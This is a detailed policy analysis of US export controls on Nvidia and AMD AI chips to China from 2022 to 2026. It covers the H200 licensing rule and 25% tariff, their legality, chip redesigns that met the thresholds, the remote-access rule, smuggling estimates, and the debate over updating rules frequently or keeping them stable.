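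Some of the rule's conditions are stricter than its summary suggests. One condition caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of what American customers have received. According to the regulatory text, BIS measures shipments of each product in total processing performance, counting everything shipped from the chip's commercial launch to the date of the application. The H200 had been on sale since 2024, so its cap was high from the start, and it will stop growing when American customers stop buying the chip.

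Another condition applies if the buyer rents out computing power. The exporter must then verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights (parameters) of a model trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. The condition would restrict a cloud customer that wanted to publish its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does. It does not appear to cover a developer that buys H200s only for its own use, so it only partly prevents the Chinese military from getting such a model.

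BIS can also interrupt the process without changing the rule, by revoking a testing laboratory's approval. It can do this "at any time and for any reason", by letter or by a notice on its website. Any exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

BIS approved far more H200 sales than Nvidia had delivered by the summer. Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August China let ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies, receive their first deliveries. American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland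 China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee later released records showing that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of these chips came under the January rule, exporters could ship them all only after American customers had received about 1.76 million of the same products. A committee could ask BIS for the shipment figures it used to check this requirement.

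On November 17 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026), although it had US approval to sell them (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Huang, who had long argued for keeping the Chinese market, returned as chief executive six days later. The January rule remains in force, so neither Nvidia nor AMD would need a new rule to resume sales.

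### How the government collects the 25%

The BIS rule does not mention the payment. Trump imposed it separately on January 14, 2026, as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. For an H200 bound for China, the process works like this:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it to the United States, because BIS requires testing there.
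3. The customs service collects 25% of the chip's value.
4. The laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
5. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its BIS license.

The tariff on a chip valued at $30,000 would therefore be $7,500, while an identical chip for an American data center would be exempt. Trump's proclamation also exempts chips for repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and government, and lets the commerce secretary exempt other uses. These exemptions make it unclear whether the tariff would apply to any chip for domestic use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

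### Whether the tariff is an export tax

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. Wyden and Neal argue that the tariff is a disguised export tax. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves, striking down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened the process of exporting. But it upheld an income tax on a company that mostly exported, since other companies paid the same tax.

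The H200 tariff looks more like the insurance tax than the income tax, since in practice a company pays it because it intends to export. The government requires American testing before Nvidia can export the chips to China, so Nvidia has to import them first. The government then charges the tariff on that import, while exempting almost everyone who wants to keep the same chips in the country.

Defenders can reply that the government collects the money on imports under Section 232, which allows import duties. When the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, it pointed to Section 232 as a law that does. The tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and it would not apply to chips that a company made in the United States and exported to China.

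A broader semiconductor tariff could strengthen the defense of the charge on China-bound H200s, because the charge would look more like an ordinary import duty if many domestic buyers paid the same rate. In September 2026 Lutnick said he was planning a semiconductor tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

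The government could also charge exporters a user fee for services it provides, such as reviewing a license application. But a user fee has to reflect the service, and 25% of a chip's value has little to do with the cost of processing an application. The administration does not appear to have claimed that the tariff is a user fee.

Nvidia's agreement to pay does not solve the legal problem either. A critic of the earlier 15% arrangement argued on a legal blog hosted by Reason (2025) that the executive branch cannot impose an unconstitutional tax through a deal. Otherwise, it could sell permission for almost anything it has the power to forbid.

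Bessent defended the 15% arrangement by arguing that the H20 no longer raised security concerns that required controls. That might justify allowing sales without a license, but it does not explain why the government should be paid for granting one.

The constitutional argument was weaker for the H20 because Nvidia could ship it straight from Taiwan. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that such a chip is not "exported from any State." Routing the H200 through the United States let the administration rely on a tariff law, but it also made the sales American exports, which made the Export Clause harder to avoid.

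### The ban on license fees

Separately, ECRA bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export license (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). The 15% share of H20 revenue appears to violate this ban directly, since Trump demanded the money in return for licenses. No tariff law authorized the demand, and the ban applies wherever the chips ship from.

Whether the H200 tariff violates the ban depends on how broadly a court reads "in connection with," and no court appears to have interpreted the ban. Dong argues that the government has only moved the payment from the licensing office to customs. Defenders can say that the tariff is an import duty, which the company would owe whether or not BIS approved a license. Dong's reading fits the facts better, because Trump announced the permission and the 25% payment as one bargain and the government issued the tariff and the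 rule a day apart.

It is also doubtful that Section 232 covers the tariff. The law is meant for imports that threaten national security, and Trump based the tariff on a finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips. Taxing chips that stay in the country only long enough for testing does little to reduce that dependence. Trump had also announced the 25% two weeks before Commerce, according to Wyden and Neal, reportedly sent him its findings. But courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232, so this argument is less certain to defeat the tariff.

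On balance, the critics of both payments have the stronger legal case. Their best argument against the 15% share is the fee ban, and their best argument against the tariff is probably the Export Clause. Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 to authorize such payments, but it could not authorize an export tax, because the Export Clause binds Congress too.

### Who could bring a lawsuit

A court will not consider any of this until someone with a concrete injury sues. Nvidia paid the tariff on any H200s it imported, but it had little reason to sue, since the government could respond by denying its licenses. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware for access to company records, but they did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

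Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, lists many other possible plaintiffs, including competing chipmakers, American customers who face higher prices or delays, AI companies with Chinese rivals, and states that collect less tax because Nvidia's profits are lower. Most would have trouble showing that a court could help them. A competitor suffers because Nvidia can sell to China, and striking down the payment would not necessarily end those sales. Dong argues that Trump granted the licenses because of the payment, but a judge might not assume that he would withdraw them without it. A state that lost tax revenue has a more direct complaint about the payment, but it would still have to prove the loss, which is harder when so few chips have shipped.

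Winning such a lawsuit could backfire for an official who wants fewer H200s in China. A court might cancel the tariff and leave the January rule alone, which would make the chips cheaper to export. Restoring the presumption of denial would restrict the sales more reliably. BIS could do so with a rule that takes effect on publication, and Nvidia would have very little basis for challenging it in court.

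## What happened each time the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised its AI chip controls repeatedly since October 2022. The table lists the main changes, except the April 2025 letter on Nvidia's H20 and the January 2026 rule on the H200. The last column shows roughly how many months passed before BIS amended the change, withdrew it, or acted on a gap it had left.

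| Date | Change | How sellers, buyers or governments responded | Months to next correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Licenses for fast chips with fast links to other chips | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, with slower links | 12 |
| October 17, 2023 | Limits on computing speed and density, whatever the link speed | Nvidia designed the slower H20 | 18 |
| December 2, 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies had stocked up beforehand | 1.5 |
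| January 15, 2025 | Worldwide licensing (the AI Diffusion Rule) | Chipmakers and allied governments protested | 4 |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the worldwide rule | Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries reportedly bought chips without licenses | 12.5 |
| September 29, 2025 | Entity List restrictions extended to affiliates | China announced wider controls on rare earths | 1.5 |
| May 31, 2026 | Guidance that foreign subsidiaries still need licenses | Renting chips abroad remained legal | 5.5 |
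| November 16, 2026 | Licenses for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies | China threatened countermeasures | None yet |

Most of these changes were interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS uses this procedure routinely, although Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve it for emergencies. The table omits the smaller corrections that followed. On April 4, 2024, for example, BIS fixed "inadvertent errors" in the October 2023 rules, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

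### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule required a license to send a chip to China if the chip had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting memory.

Nvidia's A100 was just over the first limit. Its datasheet gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its NVLink connection to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 exceeded both limits easily.

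Since a chip had to reach both limits to need a license, Nvidia only had to get below one of them. It left the computing speed alone and cut NVLink to 400 gigabytes per second. The chips also have a standard PCIe connection, which counts toward the total:

- A800: 400 + 64 = 464 gigabytes per second
- H800: 400 + 128 = 528 gigabytes per second

Both totals are below 600, so Nvidia could sell the chips in China without a license. Slower links hinder training, though DeepSeek's software avoided much of the delay.

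Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect the day BIS released it, according to a summary on JD Supra, so buyers had little time to stock up. Nvidia had a head start because a government letter had restricted the A100 and H100 in August. It announced the A800 in November, and the H800 followed in early 2023.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. These figures came from people familiar with the orders and do not show how many chips arrived.

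### The H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the limit on transfer rates. A TPP of 4,800 or more was now enough by itself to require a license. The A800 exceeded that threshold by 4%, and the H800's TPP was three times the threshold. The rule also added limits on performance density.

The new limits were due to take effect on November 17, a month after BIS released them, which would have given Chinese buyers time to receive their orders. But on October 23, the government told Nvidia that the license requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data center chips, according to the company's securities filing. Buyers had six days instead of a month, and Nvidia probably never delivered many of the chips ordered for 2024.

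Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 uses the same design of die as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimeters and much of its computing capacity disabled:

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

Two rows of the 2023 limits could have covered such a chip. One applies to densities from 1.6 to 5.92 if the TPP is at least 2,400, and the H20's TPP was 32 points, or 1.3%, below that threshold. The other applies from a TPP of 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. On a die that size, Nvidia could have raised the TPP to about 2,600 before reaching a density of 3.2, so the 2,400 limit determined the H20's speed. The large die also kept the density below 3.2. With the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, the chip would have needed a license.

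The table compares the chips using Nvidia's published specifications. It adds the H200 and the B200, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, for comparison. "Yes" means a chip with those specifications would require a license for export to China.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | License under 2022 limits | License under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
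| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |

By TPP, the H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power. But the 2023 rule dropped the earlier limit on link speed and did not limit memory bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed and faster memory, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with the H100's 3,350. A chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, so TPP greatly understates how well the H20 runs models. The government's April 2025 letter covered memory bandwidth for this reason.

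The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China that year, for about $12 billion. The dollar figure was the forecast number of deliveries multiplied by a typical price. A million H20s have as much raw computing power as about 150,000 H100s.

H20 sales accelerated in early 2025. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 revenue between late January and the letter of April 9, roughly double the pace SemiAnalysis had estimated for 2024. The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Some of them were surely trying to buy before a ban, but DeepSeek's sudden popularity had also created a need for chips to run its models, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

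Nvidia's revenue from customers billed in China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew much faster. These totals include gaming chips, and a billing address doesn't show where a chip ended up. Even so, the redesigns allowed a large legal trade to continue.

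### Memory and chip factories

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted parts that China needs to build its own AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed next to a processor, if the stacks transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The law firm Covington (2024) counted eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. The rule treated memory already packaged with a processor as part of the processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with HBM inside it.

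Chinese companies anticipated the memory controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM from Samsung, and one of its sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. BIS acted four months later and set a compliance date of December 31 for some of the controls, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Outsiders do not know how much memory the companies stored, but any they bought before the controls took effect could later go into Chinese AI chips.

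The next rule, on January 16, 2025, dealt with chip factories and revised some of the December definitions after only six weeks. Huawei had obtained "millions" of logic dies for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo, according to an August 2026 letter by Chairman Moolenaar published by the Select Committee on the CCP. In response, the January rule created a presumption that an advanced die needs a license. Updating the limits on Nvidia's chips could not have stopped these orders, because TSMC was making the dies to the customer's design and did not know who the real customer was.

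### The worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could get chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the strictest controls (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Most other countries were in the middle tier and would have faced quotas.

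The standard quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Orders did not count toward the quota if the buyer stayed within 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large data center companies could apply for a special status that let them exceed the quotas if they met security conditions.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful models. Companies could not export these weights to the strictest tier, and data centers elsewhere had to meet security standards to store them. Models that anyone could already download were exempt.

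*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credited the scheme with closing the loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. Only small amounts could still have gotten through, under the exception for small orders or the national quotas.

Another CSIS paper, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, was much more critical. It argued that countries denied American chips might turn to Chinese technology, so a rule meant to protect the American lead could help end that lead. The paper pointed to Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026, and to India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had built their AI plans around buying more chips.

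Neither prediction was tested, because BIS announced two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply on May 15, 2025, that it would not enforce them. The text stayed in the Export Administration Regulations for another 18 months, and the rental loophole stayed open throughout that time.

### A year of doubt about foreign subsidiaries

The withdrawal also created uncertainty about exports to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had begun requiring a license to send them advanced chips in November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule absorbed this requirement into its worldwide one. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether it still needed a license to ship chips to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

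BIS settled the question only with its guidance of May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Quartz (2026) reported that a spokesperson described the guidance as a clarification of rules "in place since 2023." If BIS is right, any unlicensed sales in the meantime were illegal. Sellers can reply that the government's announcement misled them, which would make it difficult to punish them.

There is no reliable count of the chips involved. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the number unclear. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought subsidiaries had very likely bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips "at scale," according to investingLive (2026). A headline in Tom's Hardware repeated a claim of "hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips, but Nvidia and BIS have not published sales figures that could confirm it. If subsidiaries bought even 200,000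 chips as fast as the B200, they gained about three times the computing power of the million H20s that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell in 2024.

The guidance did not require data centers to turn off chips they had already installed, or sellers to stop servicing them. It also left a similar doubt about chip factories. Moolenaar wrote in his August letter that factories might take BIS's 2025 announcement to mean they could ship dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks that the January 2025 rule required. Many companies were following the stricter reading, but he worried that others would use the ambiguity as an excuse not to. He asked BIS either to issue more guidance or to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS repealed it in November.

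### Six weeks of the affiliates rule

The Entity List names particular organizations, and until September 2025 it generally did not cover their subsidiaries. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023, for example, but took two years to add six of its subsidiaries.

The Affiliates Rule of September 29, 2025 would have ended this delay by automatically covering companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS would add the listed owners' shares together, so a cloud provider owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be restricted. Exporters would have to trace each customer's ownership, because BIS did not publish a list of affiliates.

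On October 9, China announced much broader export controls on rare earth minerals. The affiliates rule was prominent among its several complaints against the United States. Under the trade truce that followed, BIS suspended the rule from November 10 and China suspended its new mineral controls. The rule had been in force for six weeks, too short to see whether it stopped any chip sales.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

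Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad throughout this period. BIS had reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing in 2014. By August 31, 2026, the government was openly considering limits (Wang, 2026, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*). Data centers and their Chinese customers had at least 11 weeks to prepare before BIS released the rule on November 16. The rule took effect three days later.

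The rule regulates the supply of chips to the data center and does not make renting itself an export. Wiley Rein's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position but not entirely reversed it. Under a new section of the regulations, 744.24, a supplier of advanced AI chips, or of computers containing them, needs a license if it knows that the data center will exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold for customers from Macau or arms-embargoed countries.

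The threshold is about 758 H200s, or only 334 B200s, and it applies to one site or to several linked ones. Sites count as linked if their operator has networked them to share resources and balance work as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule can apply to chips already abroad because the regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. If a data center in Thailand bought 2,000 H200s for local banks and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it would need a license for the change, even though no chip had moved.

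A data center operator therefore has to find out who owns its customers, directly or indirectly, and add up what it provides to the customers the rule covers. Operators that were already above the threshold and have no license by February 17, 2027 "face future export restrictions." That threat matters because the United States cannot easily fine a foreign company with no American assets, but can stop it from buying its next generation of chips. A 30-day exception covers some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

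The separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies regardless of how the customer plans to use the chips. To use the exemption for American-owned companies there, exporters have to file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Both parts of the rule can apply to the same sale. Under the country rule, a supplier can ship H200s to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a license, but under the other part it needs one if it knows that the company will rent more than 757 of them to ByteDance, unless an exception applies.

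### What the rule leaves open

A Chinese developer can still rent a useful amount of computing power. The H200 computes as fast as the H800, so 757 H200s, just under the threshold, would take about 153 days to complete the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek needed to train V3. DeepSeek took about two months, so this would be slower but still practical. A developer could also rent from several unconnected data centers that each stay below the threshold, which would work well for running many copies of a finished model but not for training one large model.

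The rule also appears to leave out data centers inside the United States, because moving a chip from Texas to Ohio is not an export. A Chinese company might therefore rent American chips more easily in the United States than in Thailand. Section 744.24 also doesn't cover the H20, because of the chip's specifications, so a foreign data center that is not Chinese-owned could apparently rent out any number of H20s.

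The exemption for commercial recommender systems will be hard to police. A company can use the same chips to choose videos for its users and to train a language model, and the data center's operator may not be able to tell which the company is doing. BIS could demand detailed records of each customer's workloads, but customers would object to sharing them.

Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data center projects "contestable." If BIS treats past rentals to Chinese companies as violations, operators that relied on its 2009 and 2014 positions would have a good argument that BIS is changing the rules retroactively.

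Governments responded quickly. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did not condone using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Existing data centers can keep serving Chinese customers until the February deadline, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect on them.

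### How many restricted chips reached China

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This is the best-known estimate of chip smuggling, and it relies largely on press reports about individual deals. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

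If the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is right, smuggling was about as important as legal sales that year. The smuggled chips would have had roughly 2.2 billion TPP if they were all H100s, compared with 2.4 billion for a million H20s. Both totals are rough, and some of the smuggled chips were probably slower than H100s. Still, counting only chips would make the smuggled supply look about one-seventh the size of the legal supply.

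Criminal cases suggest that the low end of the range is too low. The Super Micro case alone involves an alleged $2.5 billion of technology. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips, though over more than one year. Defendants who deny the charges may dispute the total, and even if there was a conspiracy to divert the servers, some may not have arrived.

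Smugglers also remained active after the H20 letter. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the next three months. That is well below the $4.6 billion of H20s Nvidia sold in the roughly ten weeks before the letter, though the smuggled chips included the much faster B200.

Forecasts of H200 sales to China under the January 2026 rule were poor predictors of deliveries, and very few of the chips had arrived by mid-July. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that the rule would allow about a million H200s into China, half of the 2 million that analysts thought Nvidia had sold in the United States. It expected this number of chips to increase the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. The Institute for Security and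 Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites a similar estimate of just under a million. Both figures were estimates of the legal maximum.

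## Whether to update often or keep rules stable

How strict a chip rule is and how often it changes are separate questions, though people who argue about export controls often conflate them. BIS could keep a strict limit unchanged for years or revise a lenient one every few months. People have proposed all four combinations of strict or lenient limits with frequent or infrequent updates.

Chairman John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China wants a strict limit that changes often. In a July 2025 letter quoted by Nextgov, he asked Commerce for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above what Chinese chipmakers can produce. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators of both parties introduced in December 2025, would instead set a strict limit and keep it fixed for 30 months, requiring Commerce to deny licenses for any chip better than those China could already buy.

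The January 2026 rule loosened controls by opening the way for H200 sales, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended it by arguing that controls should evolve with technology. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues that Congress should keep chip provisions out of the annual defense bill to avoid harming the industry. That would leave the January policy in place unless BIS changed it.

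People who favor frequent updates may want China to get more chips or fewer, and so may people who favor stable rules.

### The case for frequent updates

Supporters of frequent updates argue that chips improve so quickly that any threshold BIS writes into a rule will soon be out of date. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, and the B200, announced in 2024, has 36,000. That is a sevenfold increase in just under four years, or a doubling about every 16 months, though some of it comes from joining two large dies in one chip.

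But a fixed limit gets stricter relative to the best American chips as those chips improve. The threshold of 4,800 is 96% of the A100's TPP but only 13% of the B200's. If the goal is to keep China far behind the newest American hardware, BIS can leave the limit unchanged. Rapid progress is a better argument for raising limits, which is how Kessler used it.

Moolenaar avoids this problem by comparing American exports with Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. Denying China a chip with a TPP of 5,000 would achieve little if its factories could make plenty of Ascends. They cannot yet, so the limit still restricts how much computing power China can install. Chips improve fast, but BIS cannot tell from that alone whether to raise or lower the limits.

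Fixed limits also encourage companies to design products that fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the A800, the H800 and the H20. BIS took 18 months to restrict the H20. With a review every six months, it could have acted in the spring of 2024, before Nvidia delivered most of the million or so H20s that SemiAnalysis expected the company to sell in China that year.

Chipmakers can fairly respond that they were obeying the rule. If BIS thought a chip like the H20 was dangerous, it should have set the threshold lower. Regular reviews would also encourage Chinese buyers to stock up before each one. BIS can prevent much of this stockpiling by making changes take effect immediately. GAO found that, for this reason, BIS made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before the comment period ended. Companies might also hesitate to design a chip for China if BIS could restrict it within months.

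New routes around the rules are a different problem, because a limit on chip speed does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained on December 3, 2026, that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix. He wanted the door to China "slammed shut" and locked. BIS had issued its remote-access rule 17 days earlier. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive.

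A review schedule might not have closed this gap any sooner. The AI Diffusion Rule would have mostly closed it, but BIS chose not to enforce that rule. Officials knew about the problem and disagreed over the remedy. A schedule could at least make BIS explain to Congress, on a fixed date, why it had not acted, which would be useful but would not guarantee that BIS kept the controls up to date.

The last premise is that delay does more harm than error. BIS can lift a mistaken restriction, but it cannot retrieve a chip from a data center in China. If Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did buy Blackwell chips without licenses, the May 2026 guidance did not undo those sales. Trump administration officials dispute whether the rules ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

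The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 is the best example of a damaging error. Career staff had warned Kessler that it would be hard to implement, according to people cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026 reprinted by Transport Topics. Another person familiar with the bureau denied this. After China responded with its rare earth controls, the United States suspended the rule, which showed China that it could win such concessions through pressure.

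Supporters of frequent updates can reply that the Affiliates Rule was unusually broad because it affected exporters in every industry, whereas a new chip threshold affects a handful of products. Mistakes in chip rules should therefore cost exporters less, although the H20 restriction still cost Nvidia $4.5 billion.

### The case for stable rules

Chip companies commit money years before they sell a chip, because they have to design it, reserve factory capacity and order memory. A sudden rule can leave them with stock that nobody else wants, as happened to Nvidia with the H20.

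The argument is weaker for chips adapted for China, such as the A800 and H20, which Nvidia did not have to plan years ahead. Memory and packaging orders are harder to change, so BIS could reduce the losses by exempting goods already in production. But that would also allow more exports of the restricted chips.

Industry's main argument is that uncertainty sends customers to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. But the market was growing so fast that Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong had nearly tripled over its previous two fiscal years, even as its share fell.

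The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main lobby group, has concentrated on slow licensing. In a letter quoted by Transport Topics, it told Commerce that delays "undermine U.S. competitiveness." Two surveys from 2026 support the complaint:

- CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports answers from 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. More than half had lost business because of licensing delays, and 88% had foreign competitors with comparable products. China was the country they named most often.
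- Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, also surveyed 31 companies, for the US-China Business Council. Of those answering, 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays, and 82% said other suppliers offered comparable versions of the items awaiting licenses.

Both surveys are weak evidence about AI chips. Trade associations distributed the first one, and CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences were more likely to respond. Zheng's figures on lost sales and alternatives are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that only 11 companies answered those questions. These companies came from several industries, and the existence of a Chinese substitute for an industrial sensor is little evidence that there is one for an H200.

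The evidence on AI chips suggests that switching is hard. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis of how H200 sales would add to China's computing power estimates that China will produce the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, thinks the controls have slowed China's production of the most advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). He also urged careful calibration of any new controls.

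The effects of uncertain rules are also hard to separate from the effects of strict ones. A ban that never changed would push buyers toward Huawei at least as hard as a rule that changed every year. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and the H200, Chinese officials discouraged or limited purchases, so stable American rules would not have guaranteed Nvidia's sales. A company planning a data center may prefer a slower chip that is certain to arrive, so unpredictability probably does some extra damage, but nobody has measured how much.

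Allies have trouble keeping up with frequent changes because most have to amend their own laws or regulations to match. BIS admits in its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 that American and allied controls still differ, particularly on chipmaking equipment. The BIS office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff left by April 2026, according to Transport Topics.

Allied laws matter less for finished AI chips. American rules already apply to chips made in Taiwan with American technology, so BIS can change a threshold without waiting for allies. It depends on allies much more for enforcement, where it needs the police in Singapore or Malaysia, and for equipment, where Dutch and Japanese companies are major suppliers. This is a good reason to change equipment controls less often than chip controls.

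Compliance staff also need time to learn each rule. A December 2024 GAO audit described by MeriTalk found that American companies had difficulty complying with the first three chip rules. Informal changes can be even harder to follow. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule remained legally in effect, and companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In Zheng's survey, 48% of companies complained of unclear policy interpretations, and 38% complained of the growing use of tools such as "is informed" letters.

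Smaller server makers and data center operators have a stronger complaint than Nvidia, which can afford as many export lawyers as it needs. The companies in the CSIS survey are also mostly large, and nearly all have full-time compliance staff. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application, which a small company may be unable to do.

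Better communication would solve part of this problem without slowing updates to the rules. *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS commentary (Powers, 2026), finds that Commerce is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. BIS has reportedly stopped most meetings of its technical advisory committees, where companies used to warn it about mistakes in the rules. Those meetings would be more necessary if the rules changed more often.

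Supporters of strict controls also have a reason to want stable rules, because if BIS can tighten a rule quickly, it can also loosen it quickly. BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, and by July it had agreed to license it. More recently, in a July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had changed the United Arab Emirates' status so that G42, an Emirati AI company, could get advanced chips without a license. She cited concerns about diversion to China.

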